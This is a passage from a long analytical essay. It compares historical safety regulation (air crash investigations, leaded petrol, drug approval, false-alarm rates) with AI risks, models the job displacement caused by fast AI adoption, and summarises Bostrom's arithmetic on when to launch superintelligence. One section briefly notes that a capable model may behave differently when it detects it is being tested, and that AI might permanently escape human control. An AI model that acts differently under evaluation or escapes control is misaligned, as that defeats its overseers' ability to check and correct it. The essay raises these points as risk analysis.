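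Better engines, radar and navigation also made flying safer. No group of airlines had the new technology without the investigations, so nobody can say how much of the 97 percent each contributed. The investigations plausibly helped, because regulators turned many findings into requirements for every airline. After the TWA crash, for instance, American airliners had to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

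Even this system fails when someone knows about a danger and doesn't stop. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The grounding that followed lasted 20 months in the United States. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, much more than it would have cost to ground the fleet for a few months after the first crash.

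### Leaded petrol, from 1922 to 2021

The Greek physician Dioscorides wrote nearly 2,000 years ago that lead makes the mind give way, a line Herbert Needleman and David Gee quote in their chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. When General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, its managers knew it was poisonous, but they could still dispute whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt anyone.

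In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol first went on sale, William Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that it posed a serious danger to public health. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while the Surgeon General convened a committee.

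The committee had seven months, in which it examined 252 men, some of whom worked around leaded petrol, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might reveal slower damage, and asked for the research to continue at public expense. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government never funded the research. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded, was the leading expert for the next four decades. He held that critics had to demonstrate harm before anyone restricted the product. He found lead in people who lived far from traffic and took this as a sign that lead in the body was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that those people were contaminated as well, and that their lead levels were far above those of preindustrial people.

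The main push to remove lead from petrol came from efforts to reduce smog. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975, and lead ruins them, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of concerns about children's brains. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. This provided the missing evidence linking the two. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a cut of about 90 percent in the lead that refiners could still add. It expected this to cost them about $600 million a year and to bring several times as much in benefits. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

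Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 each on average, because of childhood exposure to leaded petrol. They had to reconstruct how much lead people had in their blood decades ago, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact number.

A reasonable official in 1926 might have hesitated to ban lead in petrol on the evidence available. Blending in alcohol also reduced knock, but it needed much larger volumes and would have been expensive in many places. The failure to do the follow-up research is much harder to defend. A few hundred blood tests a year would have cost almost nothing compared with the profits from the additive, and might have brought the phase-out forward by decades.

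### Lawsuits and paid evidence

Liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, prevented surprisingly little harm in these cases. Many steamboat owners had no assets to pay damages with. A child who lost a few IQ points to leaded exhaust could never have shown whose petrol was responsible, or even that the loss had occurred. Thalidomide's victims had visible injuries and an obvious defendant, and some companies paid compensation, but only after the drug had left the market.

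The threat of lawsuits can also drive a safe, useful product off the market. In 1983 the successor to Richardson-Merrell stopped selling Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, while facing claims that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claims, but the same combination of ingredients did not return to the American market until 2013. Liability works best when the cause of the harm is easy to trace and the defendant can afford the damages.

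Inspection and approval also depend on who produces the evidence. Steamboat owners paid the ineffective inspectors of 1838, and the additive industry paid Kehoe. Ruthenberg reports that Richardson-Merrell's medical director wrote an article on thalidomide in pregnancy that appeared under an independent doctor's name. The 1852 inspectors and Kelsey could refuse approval, and their pay did not depend on the companies they were judging.

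### How many warnings are false alarms?

All four of these cases involve real dangers, which makes precaution look better than it may deserve. The same problem affects the best-known collection of such histories, the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. Most of its cases are missed warnings, so it can't show how often warnings are right. The first volume goes back to reports of radiation injuries in 1896 and of asbestos disease in 1898. In it, the agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign, which helps explain why governments wait.

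The editors of the first volume had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but found none of them suitable. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later science showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the danger did not exist. It classified the cases as follows:

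| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did little damage that year.

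The four false alarms make up less than 5 percent of the 88 cases, but that is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 include cases that are neither confirmed risks nor false alarms. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms, the share is 4 in 32, or one in eight. If the unsettled cases are added and half of them eventually prove harmless, it rises to 20 in 64, or 31 percent. The definition of a false alarm also excludes Bendectin, because a company withdrew it and no regulator banned it, though the women who went without it lost just as much as they would have under a ban.

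The way Hansen and Tickner found their cases adds two opposing biases. They started from lists by critics of regulation, who were looking for mistakes, so false alarms should be more common on those lists than among regulations in general. But critics can only list mistakes they can see, so they would have missed any rule that stopped a harmless product before anyone had developed it. No one knows how large either bias is, so the count is weak evidence about precaution as a whole. It does show that some prominent critics were careless with their examples of false alarms, which included acid rain and damage to the ozone layer.

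The verdicts are also disputed. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier paper on the same 88 cases, Cox (2007) objected that the earlier paper had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argued that criteria like these could have caused it to miss false alarms.

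The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better list, 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971 that another researcher had collected by 1977, and checked them a generation later. Eighteen of the warnings had been valid and 13 had not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a false alarm rate of 42 percent and far above the European count. Part of the difference is due to Mazur including warnings whether or not a government acted on them. His list isn't a random sample either, since it contains only warnings that became controversial. He also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage made no difference.

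Precaution can be worthwhile even when 42 percent of warnings are false. Suppose that acting on a warning costs the same whether or not it is true, and fully prevents the harm if it is. With 58 percent of warnings valid, acting on all of them is worthwhile if the average harm from a true one is more than about 1.7 times the cost of acting. The harms of asbestos and lead are well above that threshold, but those of a marginal food additive might not be.

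False alarms can do serious harm too. In 1976 the American government vaccinated 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December it had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the official in charge thought distribution would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner tell this story fairly and argue that the decision was defensible at the time, but their conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced" goes further than their evidence.

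### Accidents that nobody can learn from

Most of these safeguards came from studying accidents that happened more than once and that society survived. Some AI harms fit this pattern well. Fraud, faulty code and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face happen repeatedly, and investigators can examine them and share their findings with other developers.

Developers could not try again after a permanent loss of control over AI, so they would have to judge the danger from a record without any such failures. A short record of that kind is weak evidence of safety. If each new frontier model carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still be an 82 percent chance that 20 models in a row caused none. Ruling out a 1 percent risk with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 300 comparable models without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed too much to be comparable long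 before then.

Delay also loses one of its advantages. Kelsey could wait for evidence from a country that had already taken the risk, but if people everywhere lost control of AI, no country would be left to learn from the mistake. Liability has the same weakness it had on the rivers, but to a greater degree, because no company could pay for such a disaster and there might be no court to order it to.

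Investigators can sometimes arrange a failure that hurts nobody, as they did when they tested a Comet fuselage in a water tank. AI developers do something similar when they test models in isolation. But a capable model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, while metal cracks the same way with or without passengers, so a good result from a model is less reassuring than an intact fuselage. Near misses are useful only if small failures have the same causes as the catastrophic one, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

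Governments have occasionally acted before the worst happened. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But regulators had a specific chemical theory that chemists could test in the lab, and manufacturers had other ways to propel a spray. Nobody has a comparably precise theory of when an AI system would escape control, and developers don't agree on a safer substitute.

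## Displaced workers and the speed of adoption

Machines have displaced workers many times, so economists can study this harm through past cases, which don't exist for a permanent loss of control over AI. The best-known case is early industrial Britain, where wages may have lagged behind output for two generations.

### Engels' pause

From 1780 to 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by only 12 percent, according to figures the economic historian Robert Allen used in *Engels' pause* (2009). Someone who started work in 1780 would have spent their whole working life in this period, which Allen named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

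Allen thinks the pause came from the way the economy grew. New machines raised the annual return on capital from about 10 percent to more than 20. Owners reinvested much of their profit, but it took them until mid-century to build as much capital as the new technology could use, and wages didn't keep up with output until then. If he is right, a heavy tax on profits in 1820 might also have delayed the recovery in wages.

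Historians disagree about how large the pause was. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer output data and found that output per worker rose by 38 percent over those 60 years. Estimates of real wage growth vary much more. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 percent and Gregory Clark at 46.5 percent, which would mean there was no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts prefers Clark's wage figures, but Crafts finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, at about 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Pay roughly kept up with the value of what Britain produced, but manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food.

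If expensive food was a large part of the problem, Parliament could have helped by repealing the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, well before 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these laws, so he suspects they were incidental. Cheaper bread might still have made a difference.

The workers who lost most hardly show up in a national average. Handloom weavers did well at first because machine spinning made their yarn cheap, but their wages collapsed once factories adopted the power loom (MIT Stone Center, 2026). *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the economist David Ricardo had expected machines to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles. Cheaper bread would have eased the weavers' poverty but not brought back their trade. They also needed an income while they found other work, and more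 bargaining power than they had under the laws that banned trade unions until 1824.

If the power loom had spread more slowly, more of the older weavers might have retired before it reached them, and more of their children might have learned another trade. Economists can't check this against history, because the loom spread through Britain only once, but they can use a model to change the speed of adoption while holding everything else the same.

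### How a queue turns speed into harm

In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026) compares two transitions that each eventually automate 35 percent of labour tasks, but at different speeds. A tenth of this automation has already happened at the start, so the rest displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce. Adoption begins slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Getting from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. At its peak, the slower transition displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and the faster one almost 9 percent.

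To get back to work, displaced people need instructors, training places, credentials and advice. Governments and firms can add these, but not overnight, so a queue forms. The rate at which each worker completes the process falls to this fraction of its normal level:

(1 − e⁻ˣ) / x

Here e is about 2.718, and x is the number of people a year who would get through if nothing held them up, divided by the most the system can handle in a year. When x is near 0, there is almost no queue and the fraction is close to 1. At x = 1 it is (1 − 0.368) / 1, or 63 percent. At x = 3 it is (1 − 0.050) / 3, or 32 percent.

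Levy Yeyati uses American training records to set the normal rate, at which people take an average of nine and a half months to retrain and find a job. The average would rise to 15 months if the queue stayed at x = 1, and to two and a half years if it stayed at x = 3. Tripling the queue increases the number of people who get through each year by only 50 percent, because the system is already close to its limit.

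Workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, and some take it because it is worth more to them than waiting. A longer queue makes waiting worth less because it delays their next job. A faster transition also sends more retrained workers into the same sectors at once, which temporarily lowers pay there.

Levy Yeyati's main result assumes that the system can handle 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, the same as the slower transition's peak. Under that assumption, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently in the slower transition and 26 percent in the faster one, or about 2.5 percent and 8.2 percent of the whole workforce. Only the increase is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati set the 8 percent to match a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans. In that survey, about 4 percent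 of those under 35 had left the labour force, compared with 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67.

The faster transition also brings the gains from automation sooner. Levy Yeyati finds that it breaks even on welfare if full adoption raises labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent. To break even on market output alone, it needs a gain of 12.0 percent. The welfare threshold is lower because he values time outside the labour force at 58 percent of lost earnings. He compares these thresholds with two ten-year OECD scenarios, with gains of about 4.1 and 9.4 percent. The larger gain exceeds the welfare threshold but not the output threshold, and the smaller gain is below both.

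The welfare threshold depends heavily on a few of his assumptions:

| Assumption | Productivity gain needed to break even on welfare |
|---|---|
| Main case | 7.2% |
| Twice the retraining capacity | 3.4% |
| Half the retraining capacity | 9.0% |
| Capacity grows by 5% a year | 6.5% |
| 25% of tasks eventually automated | 3.8% |
| 45% of tasks eventually automated | 9.9% |
| Time outside work worth 30% of lost earnings | 9.5% |

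The threshold doesn't keep rising as retraining gets scarcer. With a sixth of the main retraining capacity, it is 7.6 percent, because so many workers give up even in the slower transition that extra speed adds less harm. Slowing down would help less in a country with so little retraining, though its displaced workers would be worse off at either speed.

The model also shows why employers might automate too early. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition causes a loss equal to 2.51 years of average earnings. Of this, 1.22 years come from that worker's own transition, and the other 1.29 fall on other people in the queue. If the displacement happens five years later, the loss to others is only 0.46 years. A little over a quarter of that drop comes from discounting later losses, and the rest from a shorter queue. So even an employer that fully compensated everyone it laid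 off would have too little reason to wait.

Retraining capacity is the weakest part of the model, because Levy Yeyati assumes it rather than measuring it. In the United States, with a labour force of about 170 million, his main case implies roughly 4.5 million successful moves a year. That looks optimistic, since the main federal training programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in programme year 2024. But most people find work without formal training, and American employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026 alone, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Many of those hires were ordinary job changes, so the total doesn't show how many displaced workers the economy could absorb.

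### Slowing automation and taxing it

Fast adoption can also do harm without any queue, because displaced workers can't easily borrow. Someone whose income falls now and recovers in ten years would like to spend some of the later income early, but banks rarely lend against it. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that companies automate too fast when workers can't borrow. A company weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate, and ignores that it is cutting workers' incomes when they need the money most.

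Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data, including wages since 1980. The best policy they find slows automation, raising its half-life, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22. It does this with a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is almost gone by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is small, at 0.20 percent. The case for the tax assumes that the government can't give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to pay the average worker in an automated occupation about $20,000.

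Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also favour a temporary tax. For the technologies that replaced routine jobs from 1985, they put it at 7.5 to 10 percent in the first decade. But they estimate no gain from slower technological progress itself, even without a tax.

For example, suppose a task used to cost $100 in wages and a machine can now do it for $90. Anyone who still wants to do it by hand has to accept $90. A $5 tax on each use of the machine would raise their pay to $95, and the government would collect the $5. If there were instead no tax but a less advanced machine that cost $95 to run, workers would also earn $95, but the extra $5 would be spent on electricity and parts.

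An AI developer that holds back a model to protect jobs is slowing progress rather than taxing it, which is an inefficient way to help workers if Lehr and Restrepo are right. But their estimate comes from a much slower transition, in which about 2.7 percent of workers in the affected jobs moved to other work each year. It also leaves out congestion. In their model and in Beraja and Zorzi's, retraining takes no longer when more people need it. If Levy Yeyati is right that it does take longer, slowing down has a benefit that both pairs of economists miss. He says the next step is to measure how completion rates change as the queue for retraining grows.

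AI may also have reached the jobs that displaced workers would move to. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) asked the AI model GPT-4o to judge whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations, and it rated about a third of the tasks as feasible for AI. These tasks cluster in cognitive work, so an analyst who looks for another job that uses the same skills is likely to face competition from AI there too.

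Fan then compared two speeds of automation. When it spreads gradually, as in past decades, movement between occupations absorbs about two-thirds of the shift in demand for labour, and workers recover about half of their wage losses by moving. If AI automation reached the same scale by 2030, movement would absorb less than a third of the shift at first, and workers would recover about a third of their losses. The 2030 date is a scenario, not a forecast. Fan also takes the list of occupations as given, so workers in the model cannot move into new occupations that AI creates.

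### Jobs and AI in 2026

There had been no wave of AI layoffs in the United States by the end of 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. However, the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). In mid-November, Lichtenberg wrote that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. Companies attributed about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October and 208,000 since May 2023, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month in total.

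The clearest warning is the fall in employment among the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and studied records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

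Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than among ADP's clients, which are mostly larger firms. But higher interest rates have become a less convincing explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

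*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports another estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The researchers who made the estimate think the shortfall comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs. They also mention interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. A trend line from 2005 to 2019 is only a rough guide to 2026.

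Several studies find no overall effect. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports a 2025 finding that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites another study that found no aggregate effect, and one by Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, that links exposure to AI with higher employment across whole sectors. These results are compatible with a real loss of employment among people in their early twenties, because that group is too small to move national totals much. Even in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

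So far, there is little sign of the queue that Levy Yeyati models. The people who may be losing out are mostly those who were never hired, rather than displaced workers. They can't retire early, and they lack the experience that helps older workers change jobs. The unemployment rate could also fail to reflect the harm Levy Yeyati describes, because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

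Displacement may come later and all at once. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to have a larger effect after 2027, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimated that it could displace up to 9 percent of workers. Lichtenberg notes that the share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, companies could adopt it gradually for years and then shed many of the affected workers within months, leaving a long queue of displaced workers despite the slow adoption. But *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) finds that firms vary widely in how quickly they adopt AI, which should spread some of the displacement over time.

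### What developers, employers and governments can do

Postponing a model's release does not by itself spread out the job losses. If the model arrives six months late and employers adopt it just as fast, just as many people will be looking for training and work at once, six months later. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to add training places or find other work for people. To spread out the losses, a developer would have to limit how quickly customers can replace staff, for instance by raising the number of AI agents each customer may run in steps over several years. Customers in a hurry would go to a rival, so the limit would work much better if it applied to every developer. It would also postpone any benefits from the model.

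Giving advance notice of displacement costs less than delaying it. American law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but that is too short to set up a training course and doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job. A developer often knows months before release which tasks its next model can do, and it could tell colleges, employers and job centres. In Levy Yeyati's model, a displacement at the peak imposes a loss on others equal to 1.29 years of earnings. Doubling retraining capacity cuts that loss to 0.31 years, while postponing the displacement by five years cuts it only to 0.46.

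Advance warning can also mislead people. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment has fallen since then. His forecast could still come true by 2030, but if it is a false alarm, a student who gave up a good career because of it would be worse off. Developers know much more about what their models can do than about how employers will respond, so they would do better to publish test results for particular tasks than forecasts of total job losses.

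Sharing data also places little burden on developers. Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate occupations where AI replaces people from those where it helps them. Chatterji and colleagues linked records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, to workers' roles and companies' finances. Only the developers have such records, and they choose what to release. Government statisticians could learn more if they could match usage records with payroll data, under rules that protect users' privacy.

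Employers decide whether a model replaces somebody. A company can let its staff shrink as people leave, or retrain them for other work, so that they don't compete with other displaced workers for help. It has less reason to keep hiring beginners, because it pays for their training and a competitor may then hire them away. A government could subsidise those jobs. Developers can design products that help people do new things. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* argues that workers are more likely to share in the gains when AI creates new tasks for them, but that they also need political and bargaining power, which a developer can't build into a product.

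Paying for adjustment is mostly a job for governments. Helping a million workers would cost $20 billion at Beraja and Zorzi's figure of $20,000 each. A developer could contribute, but much of the saving from its models goes to its customers. A tax on AI use would collect from all of them and, in Lehr and Restrepo's model, would also support the pay of people who compete with the machines.

Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would rather use the revenue to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services than rely on cash payments. Levy Yeyati's results suggest that creating jobs would have a limited effect. When he makes it easier for other sectors to absorb workers, the gain needed to justify the faster transition rises slightly, from 7.2 to between 7.7 and 8.0 percent, because retraining is still the bottleneck. New public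 jobs would therefore help most if people could start them with little training or learn while being paid. Governments would also need to plan these jobs before the next recession, since a programme that takes two years to set up would come too late for most people laid off in a sudden wave.

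## What waiting costs

A slower transition gives displaced workers time to find other work, but it also delays the technology's benefits and prolongs existing harms that it could reduce. These losses are easy to overlook, because a patient who dies two years before a cure arrives usually never hears of it. After the thalidomide disaster, the United States made new drugs harder to approve, and economists tried to estimate what such patients lost as a result.

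### Medicines that came late

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it, the Becker Friedman Institute notes. Frances Kelsey had held back thalidomide under the government's older power to judge whether drugs were safe, so her success is not evidence for the new rule on effectiveness. After the 1962 change, the number of new drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to *Safety efficacy new drug approval*. The time needed to develop a drug grew from a couple of years to most of a decade by the mid-1970s. Critics called the slowdown a drug lag.

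The economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the law had been worth it, starting with how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. Before 1962, the size of the drug market in one year had predicted the number of new drugs two years later quite well. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) reports that this pattern implied about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, more than twice as many as appeared. Peltzman then compared the benefits of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He concluded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. A sympathetic profile, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), put the net loss at $300 to $400 million a year and added that useless drugs had not become any less common.

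Peltzman's estimate depends heavily on what people were willing to pay for drugs, although he also used experts' ratings. Someone who takes a pill and recovers can't easily tell whether the pill helped, so strong sales don't prove that a drug works. Reason's *Trends* (1973) predicted that defenders of the law would object to valuing drugs by what people pay for them, and the objection is fair. Peltzman also attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, though the decline was smaller than in the United States, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

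Later episodes support his general point. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. Approvals became faster, and *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that companies and patients gained a combined $18 to $31 billion. The rapid approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", according to *Peltzman Revisited*. The gains from the 1992 change came largely from hiring more reviewers, which a government or an AI developer can also do without lowering its standards.

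### Forty years against 1,400

Delay would lead to the most deaths if superintelligence could stop people from dying of old age. Nick Bostrom, who is best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that this possibility could justify a considerable risk, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, while opponents often compare it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play.

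His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that if the launch goes well, new medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

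(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but the highest acceptable risk falls quickly if the promised gain is smaller. It would be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already expect.

An average also doesn't show who gains. If only one person in ten ever received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years. A risk of up to 77 percent would pass the same test, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without any benefit.

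Comparing launching with never launching is also of limited use, because few people propose to wait forever. A patient who would choose a very dangerous operation over certain death would still postpone it if surgeons were improving quickly enough.

### How long to wait

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom accounts for death rates and the pace of safety research. Each person's yearly chance of dying is m0 before a launch and falls to m1 after a successful one. Until the launch, safety research reduces P, the risk that a launch kills everyone, at a relative rate k per year.

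Consider someone deciding whether to wait a little longer. Safety research lowers the risk by k × P per year of waiting. The time spent waiting is also time alive, worth m1 as a share of the long life that might follow. Against this, the person may die before the launch. That happens at the rate m0, but it costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

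k × P + m1 = m0 × (1 − P), which gives P = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0).

If life expectancy is 40 years before a launch and 1,400 after it, and the risk from launching falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has dropped to about 19 percent. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

These figures match Bostrom's, but the eight-month figure is sensitive to small changes in the rate because 20 percent is so close to the threshold. In his appendix, Bostrom converts a yearly fall of 10 percent into a continuous rate of 0.105. Putting 0.10 into the formula instead gives three and a half months.

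His results for other assumptions show how strongly the best delay depends on the rate of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
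| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When progress is slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only in between, and only if the starting risk is high. (In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who rebuilt the model found a misprint in the original table. With a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

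Even the recommended delays leave a lot of danger. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the recommended wait is nine years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during that time, and the launch would then have a 19 percent chance of killing everyone else. Waiting is still better than launching at once, because it raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

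The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, then under the formula, someone with ten years left to live should launch once the risk is down to about 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13 percent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose from an early launch. He argues that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally.

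### Patience, better lives and caution

The estimates so far give a year of life in the 29th century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom also tries a discount of 3 percent a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people can already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 percent to 44 percent, so discounting favours a longer wait.

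Life after a successful launch might also be better, with less illness and more wealth, which favours a shorter wait. But even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately regardless of the risk. With the 3 percent discount and risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting would still be better if the risk were above about 34 percent, because a better future makes it more important to survive long enough to reach it.

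Most people would also refuse a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom allows for this by giving each extra year less value the more years someone already has. He takes the strength of the effect from studies of how people value length of life. The next table adds these changes one at a time, with risk falling by 10 percent a year.

| Assumption added | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
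|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These refinements move the answer by a few years. The number of years people can expect to live after a launch can matter more, but only if it is much smaller than Bostrom assumes. Several readers called his figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it as an illustration. Raising it to a million years shortens the first delay in the table only from eight months to five. Lowering it to 60 years lengthens the same delay to almost 11 years. The case for haste therefore depends on a large gain in lifespan, but not an astronomical one.

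None of these versions includes outcomes worse than death. One reader argued that the people who control a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A serious chance of that would favour waiting if the delay made it less likely.

### A short pause near the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can run it in isolation, find out how it fails and use it in their work. Bostrom expects very fast progress at that stage, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

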